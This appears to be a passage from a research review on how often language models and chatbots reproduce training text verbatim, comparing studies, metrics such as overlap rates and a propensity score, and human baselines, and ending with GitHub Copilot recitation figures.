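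Measures that count only exact matches can miss near-verbatim copies, because a single changed character breaks a match. If a model copies 99 characters but changes the fiftieth, two matches of 49 characters remain, and the overlap rate is zero because it counts only matches of at least 50. This is a particular problem for code, where variables can be renamed without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compares OLMoTrace with another search method on code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how near the top each method ranked the true source, because the renamed identifiers had broken the snippets into short pieces that many other programs also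 contain.

Near-verbatim measures allow for small changes, for instance by counting how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Comparing every answer with every document like this takes a lot of computation, so Barmina and colleagues first use exact matches to find candidate documents and then make the near-verbatim comparison only with those. This method still misses any copy without an exact match distinctive enough to lead to its source. Allowing small changes also makes chance matches more likely, so a near-verbatim measure needs a longer minimum length or a comparison with text the model has never seen.

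Aerni and colleagues used a copy of the web as a stand-in for the models' real training data. The copy ends in March 2022, at least 17 months before the stated training cutoffs of the chat models they tested, and it lacks any private or licensed text that the developers used. Text reproduced from later web pages or from those private and licensed sources therefore counts as new, so the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on reproduction from the training data. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because developers discard many web pages before training, and a string that occurs only on discarded pages would match the web copy but not the training data.

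Searching the actual training data removes this uncertainty, but few developers publish their data, so Barmina and colleagues could study only three models. Even when the data is available, a match shows only that a string occurs in it. The developers of OLMoTrace warn users not to treat the documents it finds as the cause of an answer. The model may have produced a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language, or copied a quotation from the prompt. Even a count that understates how much text matches the training data may therefore overstate how much the model memorized.

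### How many matches would occur anyway?

Human writing also overlaps with large text collections. *Infini-gram* compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing corpus documents that overlapped heavily with them. For the median token, the sequence of six tokens before it also appeared in the corpus. Matches of a few words are therefore normal for any writer, and a larger corpus produces more of them.

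Aerni and colleagues examined whether their matches were unusually predictable. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_ℓ)^(−1/ℓ)

Here p₁ to p_ℓ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the ℓ tokens of the text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of one in 100 per token. The researchers took 50-character snippets from the chatbots' answers and scored them with Pythia 70M, a very small open model. The median perplexity was 281.9 for snippets that occurred in the web copy and 369.6 for snippets that did not. The difference per token is modest, but over twelve tokens it makes the reproduced snippet about 25 times as probable.

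This pattern fits the impression that many matches are stock phrases. But it also appears in human writing, where the median perplexity is 277.8 for matching strings and 414.5 for the others. A chatbot's memorization can't explain that difference. Wording that many people use is both easier to predict and more likely to be on the web. Perplexity therefore cannot show which of a chatbot's matches come from memorization, and the values for matching and non-matching strings overlap too much to classify individual strings.

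A better test is to compare training text with text that the model cannot have memorized. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia, taking training passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023 and controls from articles dated 2024. Ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the exact ten-token completions, but almost none of the 50-token ones.

To turn this comparison into a test of a single passage s, Cooper and colleagues compute

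p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A passage's score is the probability that the model produces its ending, and this is compared with the scores of control passages the model has not seen. The passage counts as memorized only if the estimated chance of an unseen passage scoring at least as high is no greater than a false-alarm rate chosen beforehand. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, a passage must score higher than all but four of the controls. For ten-token endings, this required a probability above 0.95, because the model could predict a few unseen endings almost with certainty. For 50-token endings, a probability above 0.0000089 was enough.

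After the false-alarm rate is subtracted, 2.64 percent of the 50-token endings and 1.06 percent of the ten-token endings show evidence of memorization. The model completes the ten-token endings far more often, but those completions are weaker evidence. The test also depends on control passages that were not in the training data, and twelve of the 5,000 newer passages contained older text that was. At the strictest false-alarm rate, removing those twelve passages raised the estimate for 50-token endings from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

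The 50-character threshold is 12 to 17 tokens, much closer to the ten-token case than to the 50-token case, so we should expect a good number of chance matches. But this doesn't show that chance explains a quarter of the overlap rate, because the two tests count different things as a match. The Wikipedia test required the model to produce one particular ending, whereas a chatbot's answer can match any string in ten terabytes of text and so has many more ways to match by chance.

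A matched comparison for ordinary answers would need a second corpus of the same size and kind that the model could not have trained on. Recent web pages are an imperfect substitute because they quote older pages and some contain text written by chatbots. Aerni and colleagues instead compared the chatbots with people who had written stories, explanations and film reviews on the same subjects. They used only human texts posted after the models' training cutoffs and absent from the web copy, so that no text could match itself. This baseline is useful but imperfect, because people sometimes copy too, and a chatbot may use more stock phrases than a person without having memorized any particular page.

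### When the exact text was never in the training data

A search can also fail to find a match for text that the model learned in training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected about 152,000 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. Then they deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. Across the model sizes they tested, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

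The researchers searched for the sources of a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates in the original training data every time. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1 percent of the completions remained. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had produced distinctive text without a similar source.

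*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion experiment on a different model, OLMo 2 1B. Many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text often exists in versions that differ only in a name or a year, so deleting one version leaves the others for the model to learn from.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately made near-duplicates of recent texts, each about 1,000 characters long. They produced up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each text, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones. After brief additional training on the corrupted versions of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

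Cooper and colleagues dispute the argument that these results make verbatim output unreliable evidence of memorization. In their view, a near-duplicate of a training passage is effectively part of the training data, so a model that completes it has memorized it. Most of the disagreement is about what "in the training data" should mean, since the deletion experiment traced the completions to near-duplicates. On either definition, a search that finds no match does not prove that a chatbot's wording is new, because the model may have learned it from several slightly different copies, none of which contains the exact string.

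## How much did the first study of chatbots find?

On average, 7 to 15 percent of the text a chatbot wrote in answer to ordinary requests overlapped with text on the web, depending on the model. Aerni and colleagues measured this in 2024 on eleven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Their 3,696 prompts produced about 4,600 answers per model, or roughly 50,000 in total before the researchers removed refusals.

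The fifteen tasks fell into three groups of five. The creative tasks were short stories, satire, fictional letters, and personal and travel blog posts. The expository tasks were explanations for lay readers, tutorials, encyclopedia articles, and news reports on events before and after the models' training cutoffs. The argumentative tasks were essays, film reviews, book reviews, letters of recommendation, and statements of purpose for university applications. Many of the prompts were a single sentence, such as "Write a satire about self-checkouts."

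### Overlap by model and by task

Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, just over 15 percent, and every Claude and Llama model was above 10 percent. The Gemini models had the lowest averages, around 7 percent. A filter may explain part of Gemini's low rate. Google's interface sometimes returned a "recitation" error instead of an answer, and the researchers excluded those cases. If the filter mainly blocked answers with a lot of copied text, the remaining answers would make Gemini look more original than it was.

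The task affected overlap more than the model did. Expository writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and every expository task had a higher average than every creative one. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 percent. Among the creative tasks, half of the short stories contained no match of 50 characters, but half of the travel blog posts had an overlap rate above 5 percent.

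Statements of purpose and letters of recommendation also ranked high, above explanations for lay readers and just below tutorials. Both genres are full of set phrases, although a request for one doesn't correspond to a single existing document, as a request for an encyclopedia article does. One of Gemini 1.5 Pro's matches was "offers an unparalleled opportunity to further dev", which many applicants could have written on their own.

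To see whether real use gave similar results, the researchers also searched 58,164 conversations from WildChat and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of people's exchanges with chatbots. They used only the first exchange of each conversation, and only if it was in English and the answer had at least 500 characters. The overlap rates were similar to those in the main experiment, although these conversations were with older models, mainly versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. More than two-thirds of the LMSYS sample came from a single model, Llama 2 13B. The selection rules did not exclude requests for existing texts, such as song lyrics, which may account for some of the overlap.

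### The longest matches

Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters. Of the 50,000 answers, about 2.5 percent (about 1,250) contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent (about five) contained one of 1,000. Because the longest matches were so rare, another sample of the same size could easily contain half or twice as many.

In a few answers, nearly all of the text matched text on the web, often because the model had joined passages from several sources. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a tutorial on changing a tyre. The step about raising the car matches one website, and the next step, about removing the lug nuts, matches a page by the tyre maker Bridgestone.

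The study lists the longest match for each model, including two models that it left out of its averages:

| Model | Longest match (characters) | Requested text | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,170 | Encyclopedia article on black holes | Prose |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,024 | Tutorial on the Nginx web server | Configuration file |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 833 | Encyclopedia article on water | Prose |
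| Llama 3.1 8B | 699 | Tutorial on building a program with windows and buttons | Code |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699 | The same tutorial | The same code |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 660 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code |
| GPT-4o | 605 | Tutorial on the transformer, a type of neural network | Code |
| GPT-4o-mini | 513 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code |
| o1-mini | 413 | Encyclopedia article on black holes | Prose |
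| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 401 | News article on gravitational waves | Prose |
| o1-preview | 305 | Tutorial on the Nginx web server | Status report of a firewall |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 237 | Tutorial on a chat application | Code |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 219 | Tutorial on computer vision | Code |

All thirteen come from expository prompts. The paper's introduction says the Nginx prompt led to the longest match in the study, but the passage on black holes is longer.

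For eight of the eleven main models, the longest match was code or configuration text, although none of the fifteen tasks was a programming task. Only the tutorials would naturally include code. The researchers examined each model's five longest matches from tutorials, and all but one contained code or configuration files.

Some of this code is boilerplate that programmers have little reason to write differently, such as the few lines that start a chat server. Other matches include arbitrary choices. In a tutorial on a chat application, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced 345 characters of a style sheet that makes the text field 90 percent wide and the button 9 percent wide. Other widths would have worked as well, so two programmers would be unlikely to choose all the same values independently. The study did not measure an overlap rate for programming requests, so its results do not show how much of a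 coding assistant's output matches existing code.

Models from different companies sometimes reproduced the same text. The black hole passages by Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-mini share more than 250 consecutive characters. A match that long is very unlikely to be chance. Both models had probably learned the text from Wikipedia or one of its many copies.

The two o1 models were early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Aerni and colleagues left them out of the averages because researchers could not set their temperature or give them a system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation. In stories and explanations, both had higher average overlap than human writers. Their longest matches were shorter than those of the other three OpenAI models but longer than those of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The results therefore don't show whether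 reasoning before answering makes copying less likely.

### Quotations with the wrong speaker

News articles should quote people word for word, so some of the overlap is legitimate, but the models did not always name the right speaker. Asked for an article on the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced a sentence from the company's launch announcement and presented it as a remark by Elon Musk. In another answer to the same prompt, it attributed nearly the same words to OpenAI. Aerni and colleagues call the second attribution ambiguous, because a reader might connect the words with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder quoted later in the article.

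Four other examples in the paper have correct attributions, including a tweet about Hurricane Harvey by the US National Weather Service and a famous line from the film *Network*. Because the researchers picked the examples by hand, they can't be used to estimate how often attributions are wrong, but they show that a model can memorize a quotation without reliably giving its correct source. A wrong attribution is also hard to notice, because someone who searches for the quotation will find that it is genuine.

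### Is it memorization or stock phrasing?

Many of the shortest matches would not count as copying in the ordinary sense. The paper prints ten randomly chosen matches of exactly 50 characters for each model. Most are phrases like "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across", from Claude 3 Haiku. Others state facts that can be worded in only a few ways, such as GPT-4o's "built as a temporary exhibit for the 1889 World's". A critic could reasonably say that an average based partly on such strings measures how conventional a chatbot's prose is, and the authors accept much of this criticism.

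The news prompts help to separate memorized text from stock phrases. Twenty concerned events from before the models' training cutoffs, such as the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, and twenty concerned later events. Only reports on the earlier events could have been in the training data, and overlap was almost twice as high for those events. If stock phrases and general news style explain the overlap on later events, a little under half of the overlap on earlier events remains unexplained, and memorized reporting is the most likely cause.

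That estimate depends on the two sets of prompts being otherwise alike, but they differ in at least two ways. In the published examples, the models were asked for a "news article" about an earlier event but a "(fictional) news article" about a later one, which may have encouraged them to invent more. The web copy also ends in March 2022, so it contains reports on the 2018 elections but none on the events of 2024. When describing Hurricane Harvey, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug", words that also appear in the web copy. A journalist writing about Harvey today might match old reports just by stating the facts, but the web copy has no reports on a storm in 2024.

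A third problem could have made the difference look too small. Google had not disclosed Gemini's training cutoff, so the Gemini models may have trained on reports about some of the supposedly unseen events. The news comparison is good evidence that memorization raises the overlap rate, but it doesn't show exactly how much. Asking people to write about the same two sets of events would show how much of the difference comes from the subject alone.

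### People writing on the same subjects

Aerni and colleagues collected human writing for three other tasks. They took 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, choosing replies of about 500 words, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All of these posts date from May 2024 or later.

For all three tasks, the median overlap rate for people was zero, so at least half of the human texts contained no match that counted. The chatbots' medians were as high as 7.5 percent. Among the chatbots, only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only for stories. The chatbots' average was also higher than the human average for stories and explanations.

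For a perplexity test, the researchers took one matching 50-character snippet from every text that had a suitable one. This gave them 34,268 snippets from roughly 50,000 chatbot answers and 2,027 from about 6,400 human texts. By this count, about two-thirds of the chatbot answers contained a match, compared with about one-third of the human texts. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks, since only the chatbots had written encyclopedia articles and tutorials.

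Film reviews were an exception, and people did the most extreme copying in this part of the study. Overlap in the human reviews averaged over 7 percent, although the median was zero. The researchers traced the longest matches in the 135 human reviews with at least 80 percent overlap and found that 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copies of reviews from other websites.

Aerni and colleagues attribute the high human average to this plagiarism, but the 135 reviews can explain only part of it. Even if every character in them matched, they would add only about 3 percentage points to the average over 4,388 reviews, assuming each review counts equally. At least 4 points must therefore come from reviews with less overlap, whose sources the researchers did not trace. Some of those reviews may be partly copied, and others may just use stock phrases of film criticism.

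The authors argue that the true difference between chatbots and people is larger than the measured one, because people without internet access would copy less. Some people who posted in 2024 may also have used chatbots, which would again raise the human numbers. This argument is convincing for stories and explanations, and makes it hard to dismiss the chatbots' overlap as something all writing has.

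The study has no human comparison for encyclopedia articles and tutorials, which were among the tasks with the most overlap. A person writing a server tutorial may well paste in a standard configuration file too. So we don't know whether the 27 percent for encyclopedia articles is more than human writers would produce, or by how much.

### A comparison with professional authors

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compared chatbots with published novelists, poets and public speakers. Their basic measure is the share of a text's words that do not belong to any match of at least L words:

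uniqueness(L) = (words outside every match of L or more words) / (all words)

Suppose a text of 100 words contains one match of 12 words and a separate one of 6 words. Its uniqueness is 82 percent for L = 5, because both matches count, and 88 percent for L = 7, because only the longer one does. For L = 13, it is 100 percent. Subtracting the uniqueness from 100 percent gives the overlap rate for matches of at least L words. The researchers' Creativity Index is the sum of the uniqueness values for a range of lengths.

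The researchers gave models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat the first sentence of a human text and asked for several paragraphs of a novel, poem or speech. They then searched 900 million web documents for matches. Before checking a human text that was already online, they removed any document that copied or quoted it. On average, the human texts had an index 52.2 percent higher than the models' for novels, 31.1 percent higher for poems and 115.3 percent higher for speeches.

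These results agree with those of Aerni and colleagues, but the human standard is higher here because Hemingway is not a typical writer. Human authors also differ a good deal. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 percent higher than *Twilight*, slightly more than the average difference between human and machine poetry.

The matches in machine text were also concentrated in fewer documents. Lu and colleagues found that, with close paraphrases included, it took an average of about 13 documents to bring the uniqueness of a novel excerpt below 50 percent for machine text, compared with 41 for human text. Stock phrases cannot easily explain this concentration, because they are spread over many pages. The models may follow particular sources, or they may simply stay closer to the typical wording of one kind of story.

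Chen and colleagues found that instruction training reduced overlap in creative writing, but another result seems to contradict this. Lu and colleagues compared models before and after training on human preferences and found that the index fell by 30.1 percent, so the later models used more wording already on the web. The two studies tested different models, and Lu and colleagues counted much shorter matches. Preference training might make a model's phrasing more conventional while making long copies rarer, but neither study tested this directly.

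Despite its name, the Creativity Index measures only how rare the wording is. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports an experiment in which expert writers made 8,618 judgments of human and machine text. About 91 percent of the expressions in the rarest quarter did not strike them as creative. A text can avoid every existing phrase and still be badly written, so a low overlap rate is evidence only of little copying.

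### Newer models

All of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced, and nobody appears to have repeated Aerni and colleagues' study with chatbots from 2025 or 2026. Barmina and colleagues used natural prompts in their 2026 experiments, but tested open base models rather than commercial chatbots.

The closest thing to an update is *CreativityPrism* (2025), which applies Lu and colleagues' uniqueness measure to passages that 17 models wrote for novels, poems and speeches. Aerni and colleagues had also tested two of these models, Claude 3 Haiku, which had an average uniqueness of 0.58, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had 0.46. Among newer models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.69, GPT-4.1 0.61, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.54 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.43. Newer models were therefore not consistently more original, at least in creative writing, which had the least overlap in the earlier study.

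Even the higher scores could be misleading. Lu and colleagues warned that GPT-4 would look too original when compared with their web documents, because much of its training text was newer than the documents or private. They instead compared it with text generated by three other models, and the human novels still had an index 30.3 percent higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4 writes more like other models than people do, but not that it copies from its training data.

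A narrow test of 2026 models found almost no copying. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, gave models the titles and abstracts of real research papers and asked them to write the rest. They searched the output for runs of 13 words that also occurred in the body of the original paper but not in its abstract. Such runs made up 0.01 to 0.06 percent of all 13-word runs for GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The longest shared passages were mostly reference-list entries and the titles the models had been given.

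This is reassuring about one kind of request, but it is weak evidence about overlap with the web in general. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each generated paper only with its original and with one other paper to estimate chance matches, so they would have missed a paragraph copied from anywhere else. Most research papers also exist in far fewer copies than a Wikipedia article or a standard configuration file, so models are less likely to have memorized them. A full repeat of the first study would have to include requests for encyclopedia articles and tutorials, and search a newer copy of the web for matches.

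## What do models with open training data show?

When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can check every match against that data instead of a copy of the web. They can also count how many copies of the matching text the model trained on, and choose prompts they know are absent from the data.

A complete search includes data from later training stages, which a copy of the web may lack. Instruction data makes up only 1.6 billion of the trillions of tokens that OLMoTrace searches. But Liu and colleagues found a match there when they used the tool on an OLMo model's solution to a math competition problem. One of the solution's calculations appeared symbol for symbol in the instruction data, though this single example does not show how often such matches occur.

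Earlier studies had compared models' wording with existing text on a smaller scale by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Aerni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues as an example of this research on linguistic novelty. Barmina and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Merrill, Smith and Elazar found fewer new n-grams in text from language models than in human writing when n is greater than 4. This agrees with the comparisons between chatbots and people in the previous section, but counts of such short runs are only weak evidence about the copying of long passages.

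### Five ways to start a model writing

Barmina and colleagues compared ordinary inputs with a prefix attack, using the same models and the same training data for both. They tested three base models:

- Comma has 7 billion parameters and trained on the Common Pile, a collection of 464 billion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text.
- DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that its developers trained on another 30 billion tokens. Two-thirds of these came from Dynaword, a Danish collection, and one-third from the Common Pile.
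- OLMo 3 32B trained on Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text.

The researchers searched both of DFM Decoder's collections separately, which gave them four pairs of model and corpus. For each pair, they started the model in five ways:

- with no prompt at all
- with one common word
- with an everyday sentence
- with a sentence close to the subjects and style of the training data
- with the first 50 tokens of a random training document, which is a prefix attack

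They collected 10,000 generations for each pair and each kind of start, or 200,000 in total. For each corpus, they used 1,000 everyday sentences, 1,000 sentences close to the training data and 1,000 prefixes as prompts, with ten generations per prompt.

To find sentences that resembled the training data but were not in it, the researchers started with sources the model had not trained on, such as Wikipedia articles created after its data was collected. They then picked the sentences most similar to actual training documents, using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. None of the chosen sentences, including the everyday ones, appeared verbatim in the training data.

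### How often long passages appeared

The table shows the share of generations with a match of at least 50 tokens, excluding matches that only repeat the same phrase over and over.

| Start | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
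| Sentence close to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Prefix of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Fewer than one generation in 100 contained a long match after an everyday sentence. Prefix attacks led to 12 to 27 times as many generations with a long match. Sentences close to the training data produced more long matches than everyday sentences in all four pairs, and seven times as many in the Danish case.

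The rates for everyday sentences fall between the rates Aerni and colleagues found in chatbot answers for somewhat shorter matches (100 characters) and much longer ones (1,000 characters). The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but their models, prompts and searched texts differ too much for a closer comparison.

The Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues suggests that few matches of this length are due to chance. Barmina and colleagues did not run such a test on their own models, but they did search for the sentences they had used as prompts, which the models had not seen in training. The longest match for any of these sentences was 49 tokens, so a few matches just above the threshold could still be accidental.

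The copies after everyday sentences were spread over many prompts. For OLMo 3, only 0.8 percent of single generations contained a copy, but 5.9 percent of the sentences led to at least one copy over ten attempts. That is close to the roughly 7.7 percent expected if every sentence carried the same risk. With prefixes, the same model produced a long match in 9.0 percent of generations but for only 22.2 percent of prompts, whereas equal risk would have given about 61 percent. Some prefixes therefore led to copies repeatedly. A user who resubmitted an everyday sentence that had led to a copy would probably not get the copied passage again.

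Only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the models' generations continued the prefix with the same 50 tokens that followed it in the training document. Most long matches therefore came from other documents, and a standard prefix test would have missed those matches.

### The propensity score

To compare ordinary use with the prefix attack in one number, Barmina and colleagues defined a propensity score:

propensity score = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

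Here f_p is the amount of reproduction without an attack, and f_c is the amount under a prefix attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.5 if the two are equal, lower if the model reproduces more training text under the attack, and higher if it reproduces more without one. If f_p is zero, the score is zero.

The score can use any measure of reproduction. The researchers mainly used near-verbatim recall. For each training document that the search finds, this is the share of the generation's words that lie in sufficiently long matching blocks, with small gaps allowed. They then averaged over all the documents found. For OLMo 3, the average was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 under the prefix attack:

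0.025 / (0.025 + 0.009) ≈ 0.74

The model therefore reproduced almost three times as much without a prompt as under the attack. Everyday sentences and sentences close to the training data scored only 0.02 to 0.20, depending on the pair. A score of 0.20 means the model reproduced four times as much under the attack as with these sentences, and a score of 0.02 means about 50 times as much.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so it does not show how much text a model reproduces. A model with values of 0.002 and 0.004 scores 0.33, and so does one with values of 0.2 and 0.4, although the second copies 100 times as much. The score is also unstable when both values are small. In the first example, raising f_p from 0.002 to 0.003 moves the score from 0.33 to 0.43. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two original values alongside the score.

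Using the propensity score to judge a safeguard raises another problem. If a developer blocks prefix attacks but leaves everyday answers unchanged, f_c falls while f_p stays the same, so the score rises even though no user receives more copied text than before.

The choice of measure can also mislead. When the researchers counted generations that appeared in full in a training document, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 on the Common Pile with everyday sentences, but the matches were very short outputs. The score suggests more copying in ordinary use than under attack, yet it fell to zero when the researchers set a minimum length of 50 tokens.

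### What the models wrote without a prompt

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, covered only Comma and DFM Decoder, with 100 prompts per setting and no tests without a prompt. It concluded that the models rarely reproduced training data unless someone attacked them. The revised version shows that how much they reproduce without an attack depends on the input. In three of the four pairs, the models reproduced about as much near-verbatim text without a prompt as under the prefix attack, or more.

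The exception arises because DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt, so its output seldom matches the English text of the Common Pile. Eleven percent of its unprompted generations contained long passages from Dynaword. When the researchers gave the model a common English word, its near-verbatim recall on the Common Pile returned to the level of the prefix attack.

Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching generations for each pair and setting, mainly the longest matches, to see what the models had copied. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked the result. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, 72 of the 100 were code or coding exercises. Comma mostly reproduced software licences, code and standard web pages. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic sale, rental and auction notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers.

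OLMo 3's 41.4 percent is mainly a result of how much code the model writes without a prompt. About 82 percent of its unprompted output looked like code. Among the remaining generations, 8.7 percent contained a long match, compared with 6.3 percent under the prefix attack.

Much of the copied text also appeared many times in the training data. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the first 50 tokens of a typical long match appeared there 18 times. But repetition doesn't explain all of the copying. For matches whose first 50 tokens appeared only once, Comma still had a rate of 6.6 percent without a prompt and 5.1 percent with prefixes. So a base model can reproduce a passage that is unique in its training data without being given any part of it.

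The likely reason is that a prefix attack on random documents mostly uses text that the model has not memorized well. Without a prompt, the model starts with high-probability text, which may include a disproportionate share of memorized text. This is another reason prefix tests don't set an upper limit on reproduction, but people rarely send a chatbot an empty request.

The results for sentences are closer to ordinary use, but they are not a sample of it either, and they come from base models, not chatbots. Barmina and colleagues did not test requests that name a document's topic, title or author, but they expect the rates for such requests to fall between those for their ordinary sentences and those for the prefix attack. Requests for encyclopedia articles, which had the highest overlap in the chatbot study, name a topic, so the rates of 0.4 to 2.8 percent could be too low for them.

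Comparing Comma with DFM Decoder gives some evidence about the effect of further training. After pretraining on 30 billion more tokens, the share of long matches from the Common Pile under the same prefix attack fell from 13.6 to 11.4 percent. The drop may have been modest because a third of the new training text still came from the Common Pile. The result can't be transferred to chatbots because the further training didn't include instruction training.

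### An audit of a small instruction-trained model

The three researchers behind this study also worked on Mimir, a 1.78-billion-parameter model that writes English and Danish. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe training it from the start on instructions, worked solutions and similar material instead of general web text. They used only data they considered permissible: openly licensed text, text supplied under agreements, and text that research institutions may use under an exception in European copyright law.

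The researchers gave Mimir 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish and searched 141 million training documents for text matching its responses. They found only two matches of 50 tokens or more, both after English prompts. They reported corresponding rates of 0.000056 percent for one group of sources and 0.0000029 percent for another.

These percentages look tiny because they are shares of the training documents searched, not of the answers. Even if each of the 1,000 prompts had led to a copy of a different document, the rate would have been below 0.001 percent of all 141 million documents. Barmina and colleagues report shares of generations, so a fair comparison requires the same unit. Assuming one answer per prompt, two matches in 1,000 answers is a rate of 0.2 percent. With so few matches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.7 percent, a range that includes some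 of the rates for everyday sentences in the table above. The audit therefore suggests that Mimir copies less than the other models in ordinary use, but the sample is too small to establish this.

In a separate test that provides stronger evidence, the researchers gave Mimir 64 tokens of training text and checked whether it produced the next 64 exactly. It did so in 5,562 of about 137 million cases, or 0.0041 percent. The models in the other study reproduced the next 50 tokens of a document several hundred times as often. The two tests differ in length and sampling, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Only 61 of Mimir's matches contained coherent prose. The most serious match for copyright was a predictable continuation of a repetitive traditional song.

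### What could explain Mimir's low rates

A licence has no effect on whether a model memorizes a text, so the legal status of the data cannot explain the result by itself. Comma was trained entirely on openly licensed and public-domain text, yet it produced long matches in 13.6 percent of generations under the prefix attack, the highest rate of the four pairs. Training on such text may still change the legal consequences of copying it.

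Mimir's small size is a more plausible factor, but size does not reliably predict how much training text a model repeats across model families. OLMo 3 has more than four times as many parameters as Comma but produced fewer long matches under the prefix attack. The larger Apertus model, whose training method works against memorization, reproduced none of the planted passages despite its 70 billion parameters.

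Mimir's training method was also unusual. The developers trained the model to predict only the answers in its examples, not the instructions before them, so it was never trained to produce a large part of its training text. Many of the examples were synthetic, or were tasks the developers had built from documents rather than the documents themselves. However, Mimir went through its data about six times, which would normally increase memorization. No comparison model differs from Mimir in only one of these respects, so the audit cannot show which matters most.

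The count may also be low partly because the audit looked for copyright risks, so it excluded openly licensed and public-domain datasets and the synthetic data derived from them. The excluded data includes exercises built from the Common Pile and Dynaword, in which Mimir had to restore damaged passages, fill gaps or continue a text in its original wording. The audit would not have counted verbatim copying from these exercises, where it is perhaps most likely.

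## How often does it happen in real conversations?

The tests described so far used prompts that researchers had written or picked. To find out how often people actually receive copied text, someone has to search a great many of the answers they got. Aerni and colleagues searched about 73,000 public conversations, far too few to measure something that happens once in a million. Only the companies that run the services hold much larger collections. The two main sets of public figures from searches of such records come from a 2021 study of code suggestions at GitHub and from copyright cases in New York, where experts searched millions of ChatGPT and Copilot conversations.

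### Copied code at GitHub

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code while a person types. Nearly 300 employees used an early version in their daily work, and Albert Ziegler checked how often it gave them code from its training data. GitHub (2021) published the results on its blog as *Research recitation*.

Ziegler searched the 453,780 Python suggestions that the tool had made by 7 May 2021 for sequences of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in the training code. Every bracket and punctuation mark counted as a word. An average line of code has about ten such words, so a match had to be roughly six lines or more. If the match began in code the programmer had already typed, that part counted too.

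Only 473 suggestions passed this filter, and 185 remained after Ziegler removed near-repeats. He then set aside 144 that he did not regard as quotation. These included long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that most programmers would write in much the same way. He called the remaining 41 recitations.

That is about one recitation in 11,000 suggestions. GitHub also expressed it as one every ten "user weeks", with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 13. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used the tool for Python. Someone who used it for Python every week of the year would receive about five recitations. The rate depends on Ziegler's sorting. If he had kept all 185 distinct matches, it would have been about one every two user weeks.

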